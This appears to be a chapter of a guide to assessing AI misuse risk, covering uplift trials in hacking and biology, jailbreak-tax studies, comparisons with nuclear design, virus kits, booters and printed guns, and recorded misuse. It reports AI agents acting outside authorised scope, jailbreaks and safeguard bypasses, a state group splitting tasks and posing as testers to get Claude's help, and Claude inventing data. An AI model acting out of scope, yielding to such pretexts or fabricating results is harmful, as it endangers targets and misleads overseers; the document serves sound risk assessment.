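Performance on paper should be closer to performance in practice for hacking, where the model's output is often code that a computer can run at once. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Automation* with 40 people experienced in penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a network to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly assigned one of each pair to work with AI. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network. The assisted group used Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose this combination partly because it rarely interrupted authorised work with safety refusals.

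They also had the same AI system attack the network with no person involved.

| Measure | People with AI | People without AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Found weaknesses inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

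In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. The clearest uplift was in the share who got into the internal network, which was 15% without AI and 65% with it. If we ignore the pairing, the confidence interval for this 50-point difference is about 24 to 76 points. A sample of 40 was enough to detect the effect because it was so large.

Individual results varied widely around the averages, and AI helped the typical tester more than the best one. A participant working without AI got the highest score, 158, while the best assisted participant scored 135. The unassisted group also made 16 findings that nobody in the assisted group made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

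Assisted testers acted outside the authorised scope 505 times and unassisted testers 8 times, though four people accounted for 87% of the total. Acting out of scope is a serious problem for a professional. An offender has no authorised scope, but a tool that attacks machines its user didn't choose could still expose them. Yu and colleagues didn't score whether a defender would have noticed the attacks, so an assessor can't treat the results as success rates against a company with active defenders.

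### Results for models released in 2026

The biology trials described so far used models from 2025. For newer models, the main evidence comes from trials that developers report in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. These trials are much smaller but involve people with more expertise.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 using the earlier Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic had set 1.8 critical failures as the level it would consider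 notable.

The same card shows how noisy results from such small groups are. Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 for those with its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model probably didn't make people perform worse. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap this size.

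In a different kind of test, described in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed all three pairs with one. The pairs had 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that producing such plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days.

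Anthropic treats this as its strongest sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise. The result is suggestive, but a random ranking would also put non-specialists in the top two places one time in five. Every pair also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure what people would have achieved without it. The graders' estimate in working days addresses that question, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement.

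In a separate exercise, five three-person teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. On a chemical task, seven PhD chemists with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, but that it couldn't replace most forms of world-class expertise. The company runs these tests on a product it wants to sell, and outsiders can't repeat most of them. But its conclusion is somewhat easier to believe because it is less reassuring than the ones it drew about earlier models.

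### Uplift begins after the safeguards

The laboratory trial ran without the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic likewise gave participants versions of its models it had trained without the usual refusals. Removing these safeguards is the right choice for measuring uplift, because if the filters had stayed on and the two groups had done equally well, nobody could have told whether the models were unhelpful or the filters had blocked useful answers.

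It also means that these trials measure uplift only for someone who has already got past the safeguards. The assessor has to measure separately how many hours or dollars that takes. Someone who gives up on jailbreaking a hosted model gains nothing from the abilities its safeguards block.

The computer-based study of novices did leave safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed. However, they were asking difficult biology questions that have legitimate uses, not openly requesting a weapon. They could also switch between several models, and some had experience testing AI or writing prompts. The result shows that safeguards in 2025 seldom got in the way of this kind of question, but it provides little evidence of how those safeguards would have handled someone who stated a harmful aim.

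### Does a jailbreak spoil the answers?

Some jailbreaks may get past the safeguards but make the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name. Judging whether bomb-making instructions are correct takes an expert, so they used questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They first made models refuse these harmless subjects, either through instructions or further training, or by rewording the questions so that they sounded dangerous. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

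*jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ normal accuracy*

If a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy from 90% to 45%, the model has lost half its accuracy, so the jailbreak tax is 50%. The calculation excludes questions the model still didn't answer after the jailbreak, so refusals aren't counted as wrong answers. The highest tax was 92%, on mathematics. Other jailbreaks overcame refusals just as well and barely reduced accuracy. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

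A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, many from people who had attacked real products, to five Claude models and gave the models five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a persistent user might. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length, and about 2% under the strongest jailbreak.

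The two studies' findings differ less than their headline figures do. The 92% is the worst result for any jailbreak, while the 7.7% is an average over 28 of them, and both studies found some jailbreaks that barely reduced the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues also found that the tax shrinks as models improve, partly because many jailbreaks disguise the request and weaker models struggle to understand it in that form.

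The tax still applies to some kinds of work. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, compared with 12% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test, Opus 4.6 lost about 40% on a multi-step agentic task. The main results cover only one company's models and only multiple-choice questions, and a novice may not think to try ten ways of asking.

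Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a capable model much less useful. This advice is sound, and it fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that jailbroken answers are nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards. An assessor can also measure any loss in ability directly by giving the same harmless test questions to the model with and without the jailbreak. If the model will work as an agent, the test should include tasks with many steps.

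### Whom to test, and for how long

A trial of novices can't replace a trial of experts. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that the trial covered only one type of threat. Trials of expert teams are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

It isn't clear whether novices or experts gain more. Several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may miss errors outside their own field. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, the model performed better the more expertise its user had. The choice of which group to test should therefore depend on the threat being assessed. There are far more novices, but an expert who is already close to succeeding may need only a little help.

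The time allowed can change the result as much as the choice of people. Participants in the laboratory trial had at most 156 hours and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home, whereas a real offender could keep working for a year. With more time, the internet group might have caught up at growing cells, which would mean the model only made people faster. Alternatively, more of the model group might have finished the harder tasks, where they had got further through the early stages than the internet group. The assessor should record when each person succeeds, as Hong and colleagues did, and give both groups about as long as the threat actor would plausibly spend.

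Training in using the model matters too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have checked one for problems. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. A trial of untrained people measures what ordinary beginners achieve with the model. To estimate what a determined offender could achieve after months of practice, the assessor needs another group with thorough training, or with a skilled AI user working alongside each participant.

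### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mostly on how often people succeed without the model and how small an uplift the assessor wants to detect. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

*n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The factor of 8.6 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real uplift and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. With the rates that Hong and colleagues expected, 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the number they recruited. To detect a doubling from the 6.6% that actually occurred in the internet group, they would have needed about 350. Detecting the rise from 6% to 9% in the three-task example would take more than 1,600.

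A pilot study can show whether the task is too hard before the assessor pays for the full study. The assessor can get more information from each participant by scoring progress through each stage as well as final success. If nearly everyone fails, a slightly easier stand-in task may be more informative than adding hundreds of participants.

Very small studies can overstate or understate what a model adds to a user's abilities. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a researcher with an engineering background and no hacking experience who used an AI tool on five hacking challenges and solved four. This shows that one capable beginner could succeed with the tool, but not how many others could, or whether the same person would have succeeded without it. The researcher also designed the study, which makes them an unusual beginner.

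### Keeping up with new models

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The METR article proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each release still predict what people can do. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial is fairly cheap.

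The article adds that this works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, so a trial that finishes after release is too late to prevent anything. For these models, the assessor has to rely on quicker tests before release and should allow a wide margin for error.

An old result is still useful as a baseline because the success rate without AI changes much more slowly than the models do, and experts disagreed widely about that rate before the laboratory trial. A later team can compare its own internet group with the 6.6% from 2025 if it uses the same tasks and similar people.

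### When the model needs no helper

Human trials are designed for cases where a person does the work and the model assists. Some models can now do the work themselves, and a trial of such a model may mainly measure how much people reduce its performance. In the April trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the model also wrote five protocols as an agent, without a biologist. These scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols from biologists who used the model, so having a PhD biologist in charge did not improve the typical result.

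The change has gone further in hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For such a model, the assessor should first test the agent alone, giving it a short description of the goal that a novice could write. Each run replaces a human participant and costs far less, so the assessor can repeat the test dozens of times and report the success rate, the cost per run and every point at which a person had to step in. If a novice could do almost nothing without the model, the agent's success rate is roughly the uplift it gives the novice.

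The penetration-testing trial shows why one measure of the agent's performance isn't enough. Working alone, the AI beat the average assisted tester on both findings and score, but it never got into the internal network, whereas 13 of the 20 assisted testers did. These testers intervened about seven times an hour on average, and nearly half of the interventions told the AI what to do next. An assessor who looked only at the score would have concluded that people added nothing. The comparison between the AI alone and the assisted testers rests on a single run by a cheaper model than GPT-6 Astra, so the human contribution may already be smaller with the strongest systems.

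An agent can write the protocol, order materials and interpret photographs, but a person still has to handle the cells, at least until automated laboratories take over more of the work. For biology, the assessor should therefore test the agent on planning, then give its best plan to people and test them on the bench work.

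## Comparing AI with earlier dual-use technologies

An uplift trial measures how much easier a model makes a harmful task, but not how many people will then attempt it. Earlier dual-use technologies, which have both harmless and harmful uses, give some idea of that number, because we know roughly how often easy access to them led to harm. They are also part of the baseline for measuring uplift, since an offender without AI can still use many of them.

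### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for making this comparison. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of intentional misuse that an open-weight model creates beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. The framework has six steps, adapted from computer security:

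1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the type of misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that might be and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, including by using AI themselves.
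6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step is easy to skip, but it can change the assessment. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds less risk if spam filters catch its emails as often as they catch those written by people.

The assessor can also compare an open-weight release with a hosted release of the same model, but then has to check how well the hosted version's safeguards work. FAR.AI got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hosted safeguards in about 15 minutes, so publishing its weights probably added less risk than it would have for a well-defended model.

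Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, using the evidence available in early 2024.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states looking for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers had long used automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
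| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own tools | Takedowns by online platforms |
| Marginal risk | Low, with no known case of successful misuse | Considerable, because users could retrain a model to depict a particular person |
| Ease of defence | Fairly good, because defenders know their own systems best | Poor, because the models run on phones and laptops |
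| Main assumption | Better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence | People will keep misusing models that are already public |

The judgment about images has held up well, given how many deepfake variants Hawkins and colleagues found a year later. But open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can now build working exploits, so the judgment about software flaws is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues had written down the assumption behind that judgment, so a later assessor could see what to recheck, which the word "low" alone would not have shown.

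They also applied the framework to seven earlier misuse studies and found six incomplete. On their own, those six didn't demonstrate an increase in risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the benefits of release with the risk. It also covers only harms that somebody has already thought of.

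### When small increments add up

Total risk can grow quickly even if every release passes a marginal-risk test. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and each release adds 9%. After eight releases, the risk has almost exactly doubled. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

Competition makes the problem worse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers use different baselines and compare their models with competitors' models. Each company can then truthfully say that withholding its own model would prevent little harm, because another company's model offers the same help.

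One reply is to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable and measure every release against that level, as the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recommends. This would solve the problem in principle, but developers mostly set limits on a model's capabilities rather than on the likelihood and severity of harm, so they often have no figure for total risk to compare with that level.

Another reply is to keep a fixed baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a model with other available models can be useful, but warns against making that the only comparison. An assessor can report two figures, one against the best alternative available today and one against what people could do before language models. The first estimates how much this release changes the risk, and the second estimates how far the risk has risen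 since then.

Better defences can also keep marginal risk low as models improve. But an assessor should count only defences that already exist, because people can misuse a model as soon as it is released, and a new defence may take years to develop.

### Four earlier technologies

The table compares four technologies that made something dangerous easier.

| | Nuclear weapon design, 1964–67 | Virus kits, 2001 | Attack-for-hire websites, since about 2005 | 3D-printed guns, since 2013 |
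|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A strong PhD in physics | Very little programming | Almost none | Moderate, but falling |
| Time | About three person-years | Unrecorded, but the kit wrote the code | Minutes | Probably days or weeks |
| Money | A few salaries for the design, but $60 million for the plants | Little or none | From a few dollars a month | A few hundred dollars for a printer |
| What stayed hard | Obtaining plutonium | Getting people to open the attachment | Disrupting well-protected sites | Making a reliable gun, at first |
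| What defenders did | Kept designs secret and controlled materials | Shut down email servers; prosecuted the author | Seized sites, blocked payments, ran warning adverts | Made arrests, passed laws, sued sellers |
| Harm | None from the experiment | 55 recorded infections; millions reported | Hundreds of thousands of mostly small attacks a year | Few known shootings, but many more seizures |

#### A nuclear weapon on paper

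The Nth Country Experiment tested how far a small country could get towards designing a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. In spring 1964, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their PhDs, to design one using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

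According to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's surprised expression could give away an answer. They had expected to take a year but needed three. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a weapons designer at the laboratory, told them the finished device would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

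The experiment doesn't show that anyone could have done this. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

The design was also a small part of the work. The laboratory estimated in its report that the reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The design took about three person-years, roughly 1% of the labour the plants would need in a year.

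In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, and no terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. The difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium explains part of this, and treaties and alliances probably explain some of it too. A model that gave a novice a workable bomb design would show enormous uplift in a written test but add very little to the novice's chance of building a bomb, because the novice would still need the material.

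#### A worm from a kit

In February 2001 Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutch computer shop employee, released an email worm, a program that spreads by sending out copies of itself. It posed as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. According to Cluley's *Memories of the Anna Kournikova worm*, de Wit had very limited programming knowledge and used a simple virus-making kit. The kit's author had done the difficult work, and de Wit only had to think of an attachment that strangers would open.

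The Register (2001) reported that the worm spread rapidly and led many firms to shut down their email servers. The worm didn't alter any files. According to Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author on trial*, De Wit claimed he was testing whether email users had learned anything from an earlier worm. A Dutch court sentenced him to 150 hours of community service.

Nobody knows how much harm the worm did. Antivirus companies claimed it had affected millions of computers, while American investigators could list only 55 infections and $166,827 of damage. The official figure is probably far too low, because many firms may not have wanted to admit infections. If the worm cost the owners of a million computers $10 each in lost time, the total was $10 million, about 60 times the official figure. An assessor who relies on court records alone can therefore badly underestimate the harm from an easily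 launched, widespread attack.

The worm is also famous because it spread. To estimate how often virus kits led to harm, an assessor would need to know how many other people used one to make malware that did not spread.

#### Attacks by subscription

Booters are websites that sell attacks which flood a target with traffic until it drops offline. The customer fills in a web form and needs no technical skill. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) analysed leaked and public records from three of these services. Of 50,985 registered users, 6,918 paid for a subscription. The services launched 637,381 attacks on 184,919 targets and earned about $91,500, an average of about 92 attacks per subscriber and 14 cents in revenue per attack.

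Most of the victims were home internet users and gaming servers. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Aftermath* that a typical attack lasts 5 to 10 minutes and often can't bring down a major site. Police believe most booter customers are minors, and teenagers have used booters to disrupt online school exams or disconnect opponents from a game.

Police have repeatedly shut booters down, with little lasting effect. In December 2022 they seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Just over half of these came back, typically within a day, though with 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues,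 2019) found a similarly temporary fall after the FBI took down 15 sites in 2018.

Discouraging customers may be more cost-effective. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

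Making payment harder may also have put people off. At the two services in the 2015 study that accepted PayPal, 15% and 23% of registered users bought a subscription, compared with less than 2% at the one that accepted only Bitcoin. The Bitcoin service had been in the news, so many of its users may have signed up out of curiosity, but some customers complained that they wanted to pay and had no bitcoins. Small obstacles, such as identity checks on an AI service, may therefore deter many casual offenders even if determined ones can get round them.

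Booters still operate. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that had more than 550,000 users according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. The department had already seized another of the service's domains in 2022. Greig reports that court documents connect the service to hundreds of attacks, while Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. The higher figure is much more plausible, because a far smaller service in the 2015 study launched 138,010 attacks in about eight weeks.

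#### Guns from a printer

In May 2013 an American group published plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely on a 3D printer. People downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days. Commentators feared hijackings and assassinations, but *Printing Terror*, a June 2024 article on right-wing extremists' use of printed guns, observed that these attacks hadn't happened.

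*Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* reports that police forces tested the early 3D-printed gun and found it dangerous to the person firing it as well as to the target. In *Printing Insecurity*, Walther (2014) argued that existing arms controls were adequate for printed guns but that governments needed to monitor the technology as it improved.

*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) collects 186 cases from 2014 to August 2023. There were fewer than ten a year until 2020, and then the number rose sharply. The rise is partly due to police publishing more reports, but the guns had also become more reliable and the instructions clearer. Police seized guns, parts or equipment in 164 of the cases, and somebody fired a gun in only eight. The most serious known case came later, in December 2024, when a gunman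 killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, reportedly with a partly printed pistol.

Criminals and resistance groups have made their own guns for generations. Counting printed guns overstates the marginal risk of printing, because some of their owners would have found another weapon. Printing still adds some risk because it takes less skill than older methods.

Efforts to limit untraceable homemade guns have had some success in New York. Police there seized 10 of these guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025, according to *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026). By 10 August 2026 they had seized 199 that year, down from 304 in the same period of 2024. The police attribute the decline to enforcement, lawsuits and laws restricting shipments into the city. But they say that printed guns, which depend less on shipped parts, are still increasing.

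### Knowledge that doesn't fit on paper

When Frank introduced the nuclear experiment to officials, he recalled a common belief after the Second World War that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He thought stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts, but real understanding was much harder to pass on. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed a similar argument about tacit knowledge, the skills people acquire through practice and pass on in person.

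Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied the idea to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to handling, so written instructions leave out much of the expertise needed to work with them. She argues that a lack of this expertise is the greatest barrier to biological weapons. Secrecy makes the problem worse because it keeps a programme's scientists from talking freely, which is how they would normally learn from each other. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 caused no known casualties.

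Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial fits this argument, since access to models didn't clearly help novices finish the work. But AI could weaken two parts of it. A novice can describe a failed experiment to a model, or show it a photograph, and get advice specific to that failure, which no manual can offer. An offender can also consult a model without recruiting an expert who might inform the police, so the need for secrecy hinders them less than it hindered earlier programmes.

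The argument also rests mostly on programmes meant to produce effective weapons on a military scale. Someone planning a smaller attack may need less expertise. Tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier to hacking, because an AI agent can run its own code, see what went wrong and try again.

### Cheap weapons and the spread of violence

In *Power to the People* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that accessible technologies have repeatedly spread political violence, and that the most important ones are cheap, simple, portable and widely available, rather than the most advanced. Her main examples are dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 and anarchists used in a wave of bombings, and the Kalashnikov rifle, which armed insurgents around the world.

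Booters fit her argument well, and so do 3D-printed guns, now that they are reliable. Nuclear weapons don't, because governments controlled the materials. An open-weight model without refusals has most of the features on her list, since it is cheap to copy, easy to use and has many uses.

One objection to Cronin's argument is that its examples, dynamite and the Kalashnikov, are known to have spread violence, so they can't show how often cheap technologies do so. Petrol and many other dangerous things have also been easy to get without a comparable wave of attacks. Political conflict created the demand for dynamite bombs, and an assessor who looks only at the technology will miss that demand. The argument is therefore more useful for identifying which technologies could spread violence than for predicting how much violence will follow.

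### How AI differs

Like virus kits and booters, AI lets one person's work replace skill that thousands of others would otherwise need. It is quite different from all four technologies in other ways.

A booter only launches denial-of-service attacks, while a single AI model can help with fraud, hacking and chemistry. Someone who already uses a model for homework or work therefore has most of what they need to misuse it, without visiting a criminal website or buying special equipment. This makes access a poor predictor of harm. Even a million downloads of a general-purpose model would reveal almost nothing about what people want to do with it, whereas more than 100,000 downloads of a gun design at least suggest an interest in guns.

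Models also adapt their advice to the user. If the first approach fails, a model can suggest a better one, even if the user doesn't know which question to ask. De Wit's kit produced a worm but couldn't do this. Agents can also do the work themselves. Booters already did this for one simple type of attack, resulting in 92 attacks per subscriber. Agents built on models such as GPT-6 Astra could do the same for attacks that used to require a specialist.

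A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it and cut off those who misuse it, which nobody could do with the gun plans. The company also usually wants to stop misuse, whereas booter operators wanted to reopen after police seized their services. This is the main reason to expect less harm from hosted models than the earlier cases suggest. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, which resemble the gun plans in this respect.

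AI also improves much faster. Printed guns took about seven years to go from a dangerous novelty to something police found regularly, which gave lawmakers time to respond. A leading AI model can be out of date before a laboratory trial ends. If assessors wait for recorded harm before acting, their evidence may come from models that nobody uses any more.

### Two readings of the record

People who worry less about misuse can point out that the worst predictions failed. The physicists' design didn't lead to dozens of nuclear states, and printed guns didn't bring a wave of hijackings. In each case, a difficult step remained after the information became available. Most people with access also did nothing harmful. There were 186 known printed-gun cases over a decade, fewer than 2 for every 1,000 downloads of the first design in its first two days. The comparison is rough because police don't publish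 every case and many of the guns used later designs.

The booter figures support the opposite view. About 136 of every 1,000 registered users paid for the service, and they attacked often. Registered users had already gone looking for a way to attack somebody, so the rate is weak evidence about the general population. But it shows how much harm a small, motivated group can do once a service handles every difficult step. Seizures reduced attacks only briefly, and the early calm about printed guns didn't last. A low rate of misuse is also much less reassuring for a weapon that could kill thousands, because a single success would be a disaster.

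Both views are partly right, because they describe different kinds of task. For nuclear weapons, and to a lesser extent biological ones, the need for materials and practical skill has limited what people can do with information, and AI hasn't yet removed those limits. For flooding attacks, and probably for fraud and fake images, the offender can do everything on a computer, so booters are the better comparison. Hacking used to fall in between because it took expertise, but AI agents are making it more like the booter case.

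Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate of misuse, and they are among the best-known examples rather than a random sample. An assessor can still use them by listing every step between a harmful idea and the harm, then marking which steps the model makes easier and which stay hard. If the hardest remaining step is physical, the assessor should estimate how many people could complete it. If no hard step remains, the main limits are how many people want to cause the harm and how well defenders can stop them. The assessor should repeat this with each major release, since a step that stopped nearly everyone last year may no longer be difficult.

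## Checking the estimates against recorded misuse

Laboratory tests measure what someone could do with a model, so an assessor also has to look at records of real misuse to learn what people have done. These records may show that offenders use an easier route than the one the laboratory tested, or that they rarely attempt something the laboratory found possible. No source of records is complete, and each misses different offenders.

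### Who keeps the records

| Source | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' threat reports | Conversations and account details from the company's own service | Use of other companies' models and downloaded ones; cases the company overlooked or didn't publish |
| Police and court files | Named suspects, their devices, sometimes confessions | Offenders nobody caught; often the model's exact contribution |
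| Security firms' investigations | Files and traces on victims' and offenders' machines | Offenders who clean up; usually the conversations |
| Underground forums | Adverts, questions and complaints | Private deals; whether a product works; people who never post |
| Interviews with former offenders | How a group organised its use of AI | Independent confirmation; exact prompts and dates |
| Government warnings | Patterns across many victims, sometimes from secret intelligence | The individual cases an outsider would need to check them |

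Providers can see most clearly how someone configured a hosted model because they hold the conversations, but they also choose which cases to publish. When Anthropic released a set of cases in August 2025, Constellation Research remarked in *Anthropic* (2025) that the company's transparency was winning it credibility with business customers. A provider therefore has a commercial reason to publish cases in which it caught somebody, and less reason to publish those it found late. Anthropic does publish some of the latter. Its August cases included a Chinese hacking campaign against Vietnamese targets that had lasted nine months.

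Security firms, by contrast, usually see the attack but not the conversation behind it. Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the networking company Cisco, acknowledges in *Spy vs. spy* that the great majority of AI's benefits to attackers are impossible to determine from the finished malware. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, reports that Google's threat analysts identified a criminal using an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that they "believe" the exploit was developed with AI's help. Their belief is weaker evidence than the conversation itself would be.

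### Ransomware from someone who seemed unable to write it

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a seller in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The seller charged $400 for the basic program, $800 for a full kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from antivirus software.

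Anthropic says the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix complicated faults without Claude, which also helped with avoiding detection and preventing victims from recovering their files. The company banned the account and introduced new ways of detecting malware on its platform. It doesn't explain how it found the seller or how the seller got Claude to help.

Of the published cases, this one comes close to a novice gaining a specialist's abilities. But Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from their requests, and a competent programmer might also leave the tedious parts to a model. The case is good evidence that the seller could make a capable product, but it doesn't show how much harm the product did, because the account mentions no particular buyer or victim.

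Another person in the same report, a Russian-speaking developer, already knew a lot about Windows internals and used Claude mainly to write the malware's code. Anthropic found this developer with an automated tool that analyses how people use its models. Samples had appeared on a public scanning site within two hours of Claude generating the code, so a ban the same day might have come too late to keep the malware from spreading.

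A test that counts refusals would miss the kind of misuse in the report's North Korean cases. Workers who posed as foreigners to get remote technology jobs seemed unable to write basic code or professional emails without Claude. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites, 26% was general programming and 10% was preparing for interviews. Almost any model would agree to such requests, because the harm comes from who is asking and where the salary goes. Anthropic found many of the workers' accounts by following up public reporting and information from partners.

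### A manifesto before a stabbing

In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. DW reports that the attacker had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. This use of ChatGPT came to light because of the attack. Neither the writing nor the stabbing required special skill. Help with a manifesto may affect how an attacker's ideas spread, but it doesn't make a stabbing easier. An assessor who counted this only as an attack involving AI would give it the same weight as a case in which a model had designed the weapon.

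Some cases are more worrying, such as those Timm and colleagues cite in which lone actors used models to plan mass shootings and bombings. "Plan" can mean anything from checking a building's opening hours to choosing explosives, so the assessor needs to see the conversation. Investigators may have it but often can't release it until a trial is over. The court also may not need to establish how much a chatbot helped in order to decide whether the defendant committed the crime.

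### An espionage campaign that ran mostly by itself

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group at the other end of the skill range, which Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators were well funded and professionally organised. They built software that gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and they claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

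Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. The person's share of the time was about 3% to 4%, not counting the work of building the software and choosing the targets.

The group got into only a handful of its targets. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. They mostly used standard tools that anyone can obtain. This supports the view that AI gives a state team more speed and scale rather than new abilities.

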